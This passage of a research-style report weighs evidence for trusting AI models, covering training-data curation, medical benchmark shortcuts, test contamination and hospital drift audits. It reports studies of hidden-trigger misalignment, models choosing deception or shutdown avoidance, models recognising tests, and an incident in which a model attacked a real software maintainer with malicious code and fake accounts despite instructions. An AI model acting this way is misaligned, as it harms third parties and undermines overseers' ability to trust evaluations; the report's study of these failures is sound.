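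Developers may also be able to limit the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that the narrow coding habit usually formed before the broad misbehaviour. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that a little further training on correct answers suppressed the misalignment.

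However, a model can pass standard tests after such a repair and still be misaligned on other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4o after training it on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt told the same model to put its answer inside Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%. Even after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, code-like prompts could bring out some of the misalignment from the insecure code.

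The team got a similar result with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked about boredom on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip. The training did not change its score on a standard test of truthfulness. As with the two makes of scanner at Mount Sinai, a tester would discover the problem only by varying the right feature of the input, and the harmless majority of the data made the usual tests less likely to reveal it.

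### Keeping hazardous biology out

Filtering has worked better when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a smaller final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage to keep some flagged documents. The team deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and replaced what it removed so that every model trained on the same amount of text. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

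They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model got about half the questions right, compared with a quarter for random guessing. The filtered models did poorly but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Because models can sometimes guess the right option from the way a question is written, the team also prepared versions that limit this.

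A low score could still mean that the knowledge was there but hard to reach. Many safety measures train a finished model not to use what it has learned, and a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo them. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the other safeguards tested, probably because they had little hidden knowledge to recover and had to learn the subject from the beginning.

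Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection against this. But no defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt. The evidence that the models lack dangerous knowledge therefore applies only to a model on its own, and a developer who connects it to a search engine needs a separate safeguard. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training text.

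### Choosing what a model reads about AI

The selection of pretraining text can also change how a model tends to act. Tice and colleagues suspected that stories and articles about dangerous AI might lead a model to behave dangerously when told that it is an AI assistant. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed mainly in its content about AI. They trained the first on an ordinary mixture of text. For the second, they used a word list to filter out 9.30% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added model-written documents to the ordinary mixture, amounting to about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

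Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Some questions were drawn from articles, and the model-written documents covered the same situations. The team therefore also used questions drawn from textbooks, for which it had produced no documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

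| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did more than removing bad ones. The benefit carried over to the textbook questions, but the harm from bad examples did not. Some of the benefit also lasted after all four models had gone through the same fine-tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the fine-tuned model with good examples chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model with the ordinary mixture. The drawback was a drop of at most four percentage points in average scores on general tests of ability.

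This is good evidence that curation influences behaviour, but its direction is hard to predict. After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on the ordinary mixture. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. Someone who knew only what data the four models were trained on would probably have ranked these two the wrong way round. The test also involved choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting well in a long real task.

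### Missing knowledge and correct answers

O'Brien and colleagues' results support the specific claim that a model lacks certain knowledge, and curation suits this kind of claim well. A model can't recall a fact that it never read and can't work out from anything else. A curator who is unsure about a document can leave it out, though this loses some harmless text. Testers can also test the claim directly by trying to draw the knowledge out or train it back in. These tests provide behavioural evidence, which was needed even here because a word list can miss a dangerous document that uses unfamiliar terms.

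The claim that a model's outputs are right covers every question users will ask, including many the curators never thought of. Excluding doubtful documents is not a reliably cautious way to choose the text, because it may remove the only correct account of a rare case as well as mistakes. A model trained entirely on true statements can still combine them wrongly or apply them where they don't hold.

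Removing a topic from the data also does not rule out a tendency related to it. The number sequences in the wolf experiment contained no facts about wolves, but the student model had already learned those in pretraining, and training on the numbers changed how often it mentioned wolves.

Filtering can support one of the two claims while weakening the other. Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer staff questions about infectious diseases and chooses one trained on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text. The hospital would have good reason to think that the model, used without a search tool, is a poor source of instructions for making a biological weapon. But it should also expect the filtering to cause wrong or incomplete answers to some legitimate questions about how viruses spread.

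## Medical benchmarks: good scores without looking at the image

In most of the cases so far, testing a model corrected a mistaken expectation about its training data. But a test score can also mislead, particularly with multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. A medical benchmark typically pairs a scan or photograph with a short question and several possible answers, so a high score looks like evidence that the model can read medical images.

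In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this by altering the questions. They used six leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the experiments used two benchmarks named after the medical journals JAMA and NEJM (the *New England Journal of Medicine*). As with swapping the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays, the method was to change one thing and see whether the answers changed as they should.

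### Removing the image

A model that relies on the image should do much worse without it, or decline to answer. Gu and colleagues removed the images from 1,141 JAMA questions and 743 NEJM questions. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone, which might be only "What is the diagnosis?" Each of the 175 has five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The table shows accuracy with the image and then without it. It omits the sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly throughout.

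| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged most JAMA questions answerable from the text, so a doctor might also manage without the picture. The small losses on JAMA are therefore not necessarily a fault in the models, but for the same reason the JAMA score is poor evidence that a model can read images.

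The results on the 175 questions are harder to excuse, because four of the five models scored well above chance without the information they needed. GPT-4o often refused to answer, as a doctor would want, but it scored lowest because the benchmark counts only correct answers.

The models did use the images to some extent, since every model in the table scored at least 24 points higher on these questions with them. But the usual score combines what a model gets from the image with what it gets from the text.

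### Changing the options

The order of the answer options should not matter to a model that knows the answer. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they take as a sign that models rely on the position of the answers. The evidence is weak. The drop amounts to ten questions, o4-mini's score did not change, and GPT-5 gained eight questions from the same shuffling when it had the images, so chance could explain most of these changes.

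Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. The team swapped them, one at a time, for unrelated answers taken from other questions. With the image, this should make a question easier, since an unrelated disease is easy to rule out. Without the image, a model has no good way to choose in either version. These are GPT-5's results:

| Wrong options replaced | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
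| Accuracy without the image | 37.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy with the image | 66.3% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

The fall to exactly the level of guessing suggests that GPT-5's success without images depended on the original wrong options. If the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", only the five options distinguish it from hundreds of others. A model that saw the question during training might recognise the set of options. Alternatively, a model might have learned how examiners choose wrong answers to go with a right one. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

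In the bottom row, the same model's accuracy on the same images ranged from 66% to 91% depending on which wrong answers were listed as options. This is a reason for caution about percentages in general, and a doctor using the model in a clinic usually won't give it wrong answers to choose from.

In another version, the team replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which is the sensible choice when the image is missing. They still counted the original diagnosis as correct, and GPT-5's accuracy without images rose to 42.9%. If GPT-5 never picked "Unknown", it would have four options to guess from instead of five, and we would expect a gain of about this size.

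### Substituting the image

For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one of a disease listed among the wrong options and left the text unchanged. A model that reads the image should switch to the option that matches the new picture. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to pair particular images with particular answers, but they acknowledge that the new pictures, which they found through an online image search, may have been harder to read. The scores don't support the stronger claim that models ignore images, because a model that ignored them would have repeated its old answers and scored close to zero. In one example, the original picture showed dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles. GPT-5 correctly changed its answer when the replacement picture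 showed endocarditis or lichen planus, but still chose dermatomyositis when it showed porphyria.

### Scoring 70% without sight

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, and the text alone is enough to answer 60 of them. A model that never uses the image gets those 60 right and guesses on the other 40, of which it gets about 10 right. It scores about 70%. In general, if a share s of the questions is answerable from the text and each has k options, the expected score without images is:

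score = s + (1 − s)/k

Another model might get 45 of the 60 text questions and 25 of the 40 image questions right. It also scores 70% overall, but it gets 63% of the image questions right, compared with 25% for the first model. A radiology department would want the second model but could not identify it from the overall scores.

Solving the formula for s using GPT-5's score of 37.7% on five-option questions gives about 0.22. This is equivalent to answering 39 of the 175 questions from clues in the text or from memory, and guessing the rest.

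As with an internal test score that depends on a hospital marker, the 70% is accurate for more questions written the same way, but not for a scan that a hospital sends without the helpful wording.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images but attached no images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

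Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was asked to examine a retinal photograph for diabetic retinopathy but was not given one. It still described small haemorrhages and fatty deposits near the centre of the retina. Google's specialised retinal model inconvenienced Thai patients by rejecting poor-quality photographs, but diagnosing a missing photograph is worse, because a failed upload would go unnoticed. Asadi and colleagues found that models reported the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than when software called them directly, but adding a false statement that there was one attachment removed most of this advantage.

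The team then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. This figure partly reflects guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so a model that scored 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

A stronger result comes from a small text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it did better than all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Although the training questions came from an organised, purpose-built collection, the model learned how the questions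 were written.

An explanation that mentions the image is little reassurance that the model used it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that in 38% to 43% of their responses, medical models made claims about what an image showed but gave the same answer whatever the image was.

### Erased lesions and current models

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models with a subtler change, replacing lesions with ordinary-looking tissue. Nine commercial models correctly reported the lesion in 83% to 89% of the original images. They still reported it in 41% to 62% of the 219 edited images, whereas they reported a lesion in 9% to 31% of 288 images that had never shown one.

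A model might also answer "absent" only because it detects signs of editing, so Gurram and colleagues made control edits. They took the share of erased images that a model calls clear or refers to a doctor, and subtracted the same share for the control images. For example, shares of 50% and 10% give a gap of 0.40. A model that always gives the same answer, or that only detects editing, scores 0. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47.

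None of the nine models reported a lesion in a blank image. Testing only blank images would have led to the conclusion that the models depended on seeing the lesion, when they apparently also used its surroundings. Imperfect erasing may explain some of the difference. The evidence outside colonoscopy is more limited.

Training on edited images reduced the problem. On a new external set, a model trained this way reported only 8.3% of the erased lesions, compared with 31.5% to 42.3% for three other models. But it also found fewer real lesions. It was right on 47.6% of the images with lesions, while Gemini 4 Argon, one of the three, was right on 74.1%.

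### When the test is in the training data

Contamination means test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The error bound for held-out tests holds only if the developers chose the model without using the test cases, so it doesn't apply to a contaminated test. If a model would get 60% of new questions right but has memorised 20% of the benchmark, it scores 20% plus 60% of the remaining 80%, or 68%.

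Many benchmarks are freely available on the web, so they can easily end up in pretraining text. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a report on the language model Llama 2, which found that over 16% of the questions in MMLU, a popular general-knowledge test, were contaminated. It also cites experiments in which contamination helped larger models more, which means contamination can distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores. Gu and colleagues note that many of their medical questions are publicly available. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which suggests the model had encountered the benchmark before.

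Outside testers can look for contamination. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to different orders of the same questions. A model that has never seen the benchmark file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. A tester can compare that order with 99 random shuffles. If the model hasn't seen the file, the published order has a one in 100 chance of being the most probable. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it may miss questions that the model saw in a different order.

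Provenance evidence is more direct, because a developer with a complete record of the training data can search it for the test questions. An outsider who has only the score can't tell whether the model memorized the answers or worked them out. Even a release date helps. Asadi and colleagues chose a text-only model that came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the questions were unlikely to be in its training data before they trained it themselves. But removing a benchmark's questions from the training data may not be enough. VQA-RAD, for example, draws its cases from a free online database, so the remaining data could still describe the same patients.

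### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is in a test without having seen the questions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. The benchmark measures only the ability to recognise a test, and a model that has it may still behave the same in both settings. If it doesn't, the test results could be misleading in either direction, because the model might behave better when it is being tested, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

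In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an analysis of a case where this distinction failed. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. It had described the people it was targeting as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the task in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm, but it attacked in every run when they let it continue the task. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

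Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. A question-only test would have overestimated their safety. The exception, Opus 5.5, is hard to interpret because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

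Developers can check how often a model's output mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that this rate is similar in safety tests and real traffic, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the internal activity of all six models distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts, with AUCs above 0.7.

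### Better tests

The flaws in these benchmarks are largely a reason to build better tests, rather than to give up on behavioural evidence. The altered benchmarks are themselves behavioural evidence, and they reveal much of what the ordinary score hides. Comparing accuracy with and without the image shows how much the image contributes, and replacing or erasing part of the image shows whether the answer depends on the relevant part. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did better than older ones under these stricter conditions, though by less than the ordinary scores suggest.

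Cleaning up an old benchmark is harder. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already tried to filter out questions that text-only models could solve. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

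That drop exaggerates the problem. MicroVQA questions have five options, so if three models guess independently on a question that needs the image, at least one will be right 49% of the time, and the method will discard a good question. All three models answered the remaining questions wrongly from the text alone, which helps to explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the three models. Cleaning changed the models' order on two of the three benchmarks.

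Another remedy is to keep adding new questions, as *MMBench-Live* does. *LiveClin* (2026) is a similar project for clinical medicine. New questions address contamination, since a model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when it was trained, but they do less about clues in the wording. The text-only model that beat the radiologists did so on private ReXVQA questions it had never seen, because those questions were written in the same way as the public ones.

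## How to audit for distribution shift, and what an audit misses

A hospital can use a shift audit to learn, at least in part, how a model will do on its own scanners and patients, which even a better benchmark can't show. Comparing deployment data with development data takes relatively little time and money because it needs no diagnoses. Measuring whether a difference changes the model's errors requires diagnoses, which are often slow or expensive to get.

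### Checks that need no diagnoses

The audit starts with a written record of the patients and equipment the model is meant for. Without this record, it is hard to tell which later changes take the model outside its intended use. In 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) announced its first practice parameter for AI in imaging. In it, the ACR advises practices to keep an inventory of their AI tools, with versions and intended uses, and to test each tool locally before deployment. The ACR also wants the local test images to vary in quality and to cover a range of scanner makers, models and protocols.

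The next step is to compare the inputs, including the technical details stored with each image. In Aberdeen, a daily check for new software versions would have flagged each breast scanner's update before its effect showed up in the recall rate. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 of its own radiology algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. The team uses the development data to set limits for scan settings and patient characteristics. The system sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside those limits.

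The Mayo team also counts how often each algorithm runs. One algorithm, which maps nerve fibres, stopped running because staff had changed the description of a scan series and the images no longer reached it. Accuracy figures could not have revealed this fault, because there were no outputs to score.

An auditor who finds a change in the inputs has to identify its cause before correcting for it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may have lost interest, or a database fault may have replaced their activity with zeros. One method estimates the model's current performance by giving more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Its estimate of the model's F1 score was off by 0.01 on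 average when customers' behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the database fault was the cause, which is worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

The third comparison is between the model's outputs then and now, for each device separately. A common summary is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the scores into bands and compares the share pᵢ of development cases in each band with the share qᵢ of deployment cases:

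PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Solozobov (2026) mentions an industry rule of thumb that treats a PSI above 0.2 as drift (*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*). Suppose a clinic's model used to flag 10% of patients and now flags 20%. With two bands, flagged and not flagged, the PSI is 0.1 × ln 2 − 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. The clinic has twice as many patients to follow up, but the PSI is well below 0.2. Finer bands may give a higher value, but tracking the positive rate as well is safer.

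### What a changed positive rate can mean

With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p, the share of a model's positive results that are correct is:

Se·p / [Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)]

A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 37% of patients at Mount Sinai, where pneumonia prevalence in the 2018 X-ray study was 34.2%, and 82% of the positive results would be correct. At the NIH, where prevalence was 1.2%, it would flag 11% of patients, and only about 10% of the positive results would be correct.

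Suppose the positive rate at a hospital with a prevalence of 1.2% rises from 11% to 37%. Prevalence could have risen to 34.2%, in which case 82% of the positive results are correct. Or a scanner update could have lowered specificity to 63% while prevalence and sensitivity stayed the same, in which case only 3% are correct. The two cases call for very different responses but produce the same positive rate, so the hospital needs diagnoses to tell them apart. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, notes more generally that a change in predictions does not establish that performance has got worse.

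### Labelling a local sample

The usual way to get them is to have experts diagnose a random sample of recent cases, preferably without seeing the model's output. The sample must include cases the model classified as negative, or it can't reveal missed disease. For tools that report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the images the AI has classified as normal.

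Checking negative results for missed cases takes a lot of work when disease is rare. If prevalence is 1% and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, only about one in 890 negative results is a missed case. A radiologist who rereads 1,000 of them should expect to find about one missed case.

Measuring sensitivity precisely is just as demanding. If the model detects 90% of n diseased cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

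1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

With 50 diseased cases and a measured sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error is 8.3 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. At 1% prevalence, finding those 50 cases means screening about 5,000 people, and halving the margin means screening four times as many. A small clinic could therefore test the model carefully on its own patients and still miss a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%.

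The next step is to calculate errors separately for each patient group and device, which needs even more labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labelled cases it takes to certify that at least 90% of the outputs a model acts on are correct. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of passing. Fifty groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in all, because each group must meet a stricter standard to limit the risk of wrongly passing any of them. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the 10% limit, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. Most hospitals will have to limit this testing to the few groups and devices where they have most reason to expect trouble.

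The sample also has to change when the mix of patients changes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, warn that a fixed sampling plan can hide a rise in errors. Suppose 10% of a tool's alerts are false for men and 20% for women, and the hospital checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women every month. It will find that about 11% are false. If women come to make up 90% of the patients with alerts, the true figure will rise to 19%, but the monthly check will still find about 11%.

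### Setting limits and deciding what to do

The last step is to set limits that trigger a review. These can cover the positive rate, the share of rejected images and the error rates in the labelled sample, with tighter limits where a missed case does more harm. ACR advises practices to agree on acceptable performance before the local test, which makes it harder to excuse a disappointing result afterwards, and to decide who has the authority to take a tool offline.

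The right response depends on the cause. A broken data feed needs repair, and a shift in scores may need only a new threshold, as in the two London screening services. Retraining is worthwhile mainly when the relation between input and diagnosis has changed. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared these responses on simulated data. Retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% when the rule linking inputs to labels changed. When only the inputs changed, it used 2,000 new labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

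### A bound on deployment error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that helps to explain which of these checks can do without labels. It applies to models that give yes-or-no answers. Let S be the source distribution, on which the developers built the model, and T the target distribution, on which the hospital uses it. For any model h in a class of possible models:

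ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the model's error on the source distribution, which an internal test estimates, and ε_T(h) is its error in deployment.

The term ½d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d(S, T) is the largest difference between these fractions across all pairs of models. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate it, because it depends on whether models agree with each other, not on whether they are correct. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated divergence.

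The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach. It is small if one model works well on both distributions.

The model from the start of the report that uses only a scanner mark is wrong on 2% of source cases and 50% of target cases. Suppose the class contains only this model and one that uses the lungs, which is wrong on 5% of cases in both places. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two models disagree on 6.8% of source cases and 50% of target cases, so ½d is 0.432. The lung model has the lower combined error, so λ is 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.10. The bound for the scanner-mark model is 0.02 + 0.432 + 0.10, or about 55%, slightly above its true deployment error of 50%.

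Unlabelled data isn't enough to estimate λ, because λ includes errors on target cases, and counting those requires the right answers. Suppose a new guideline reverses the diagnosis for 20% of images. The images look the same as before, so the divergence is zero. But no single model can fit both the old and the new diagnoses, so λ is at least 0.20, and a model's error rate may rise from 2% to 22%. A hospital that had not adopted the guideline could have exactly the same images, so no calculation on the images alone can show which hospital had adopted it.

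Once a hospital has enough labels to estimate λ, it can measure the model's error directly, so it has little use for a numerical bound. The full bound also includes a term for sampling error. Even for a very simple class of models, with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 10, and 10,000 unlabelled cases from each distribution, this term is 0.57 at 95% confidence. Neural networks are far more flexible, so the bound puts no useful limit on their error.

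The bound is still a good guide to what can go wrong, and it helps explain false alarms. The divergence depends on the pair of models that the change affects most. That pair may not include the model in use, so the divergence can be large even when that model makes no extra errors.

### Alarms over harmless change

Kore and colleagues studied a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. Their model checked X-rays for 14 findings. They also built a detector that reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers, combined these with the model's 14 outputs, and tested whether recent images came from the same distribution as earlier ones. The detector signalled a shift during the first wave, though with a delay, while the model's average AUC barely changed.

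Whether this was a false alarm depends on what the hospital wanted to know. The model was still about as good at ranking patients on the 14 findings, but COVID-19 was not one of them, so the AUC did not measure how the model handled the new disease. The labels also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected that software's accuracy. Kore and colleagues recommend using such alarms to decide when to test a model again, which seems about right.

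Some changes set off an alarm but are certain to be harmless because they leave the model's outputs the same. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed such a case in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. The last layer of many image classifiers turns a list of internal numbers h into outputs z by the formula z = Wh + b, where W and b are fixed after training. If a change δ to h satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so the outputs stay the same. For example, if z = 2h₁ + 0h₂, changing only h₂ does not affect z.

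The team made six changes of this kind in two chest X-ray models. A monitor of the models' internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of their outputs never did. The team then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. A hospital would waste a lot of effort if it treated every internal alarm as a sign that the model was failing.

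*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) also found that changes in the input did not always reduce performance, and that a drop in the model's confidence was a more direct sign of reduced performance. However, a model that relies on a shortcut can remain confident when it is wrong, so checking confidence can miss its errors.

Running many checks at once also produces false alarms. If a hospital monitors 22 independent features and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm 68% of the time. Methods that track a model's mistakes can also produce false alarms. In Oda's simulations, one well-known method had a false-alarm rate of 65% and another had a rate of 100%.

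### Silence over harmful change

Solozobov tested the opposite failure on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans predicted which borrowers would default. Solozobov then reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in later years without changing the borrowers' details. The four monitors tracked the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence. Their readings did not change, because none of them used the outcomes. Any other statistic calculated from the inputs alone would also have missed the change.

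In the unaltered data, borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade that the combined alert was at its "critical" level every year from 2011. The alerts may well have been justified for a model trained on 2008 loans. But from 2012 all four monitors were over their limits, so the alert level could not rise further when Solozobov added a new fault to the inputs. Solozobov recommends periodic audits with labelled cases to cover what the monitors miss.

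Other experiments had similar results. In Oda's simulations, a detector that used only the inputs raised no false alarms but missed every change in the relation between input and label. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. Their occasional alerts were unrelated to the size of the drift, and some came before it began.

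Monitors can also miss changes that do appear in the data. When Badea and colleagues repeated their work with two other models, they shifted the outputs directly. The internal monitor missed all six shifts, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones, which had made the predicted probabilities less accurate. Neither monitor was simply more sensitive than the other, so a hospital has good reason to use both.

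A detector can also miss a shift because its samples are too small. Kore and colleagues' detector compared sets of 4,000 images in most tests. When the team replaced part of one set with X-rays of men, the detector caught the change only once the replaced part reached 40%. With sets of 500, it never did. It was also more sensitive to some groups than others. Replacing 5% of the images with those of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to set it off, but for patients aged 65 or over it took 30%. A small hospital might wait months for enough images, and its detector might still catch shifts in some patient groups more readily than in others.

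Oda proposes a monitor that uses labels to tell a change in the inputs from a change in how the inputs relate to the labels. It made no mistakes in 40 simulated runs, although with so few runs the true failure rate could be as high as 9%. Late labels delay detection. The monitor detected a changed relation after about 1,300 cases when labels were immediate, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. In breast screening, where interval cancers can take two years or more to appear, a similar delay would affect many women.

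### Shortcuts that do not shift

A shift audit looks for differences between the training data and the data in deployment, so, like an external test, it can miss a shortcut that works equally well in both, such as detecting chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Suppose that in the training data and at the hospital using the model, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain and no other patients do. If the model detects only drains, it has 80% sensitivity and 100% specificity in both places. The inputs, scores, positive rates and overall errors all match, so the audit finds no shift.

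The hospital could discover the problem by calculating sensitivity separately for patients with and without drains, which would give 100% and 0%. But someone would first have to suspect the drains, and the labelled sample would have to include enough untreated patients.

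## How much each kind of evidence supports trust

A hospital deciding whether to trust a model usually has several pieces of evidence, such as the developer's account of the training data, a published test score and perhaps some results of its own. To combine them, it has to judge how much each one should affect its trust in the model.

A finding supports the claim that a model uses the right features only if the finding is likelier when that is true than when the model relies on a shortcut. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the support is:

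LR = P(finding | right features) / P(finding | shortcut)

By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the odds that a model is trustworthy after a finding are the odds before it multiplied by the finding's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

The table applies this to four findings, starting from even odds. A "sound" model is one that uses the right features. The percentages are invented to illustrate the method.

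| Finding | Share of sound models | Share of shortcut models | Ratio | Odds that the model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented, careful curation | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Passes an internal test | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Passes an external test | 90% | 18% | 5 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Passes an image-editing test | 80% | 20% | 4 | 30 to 1 |

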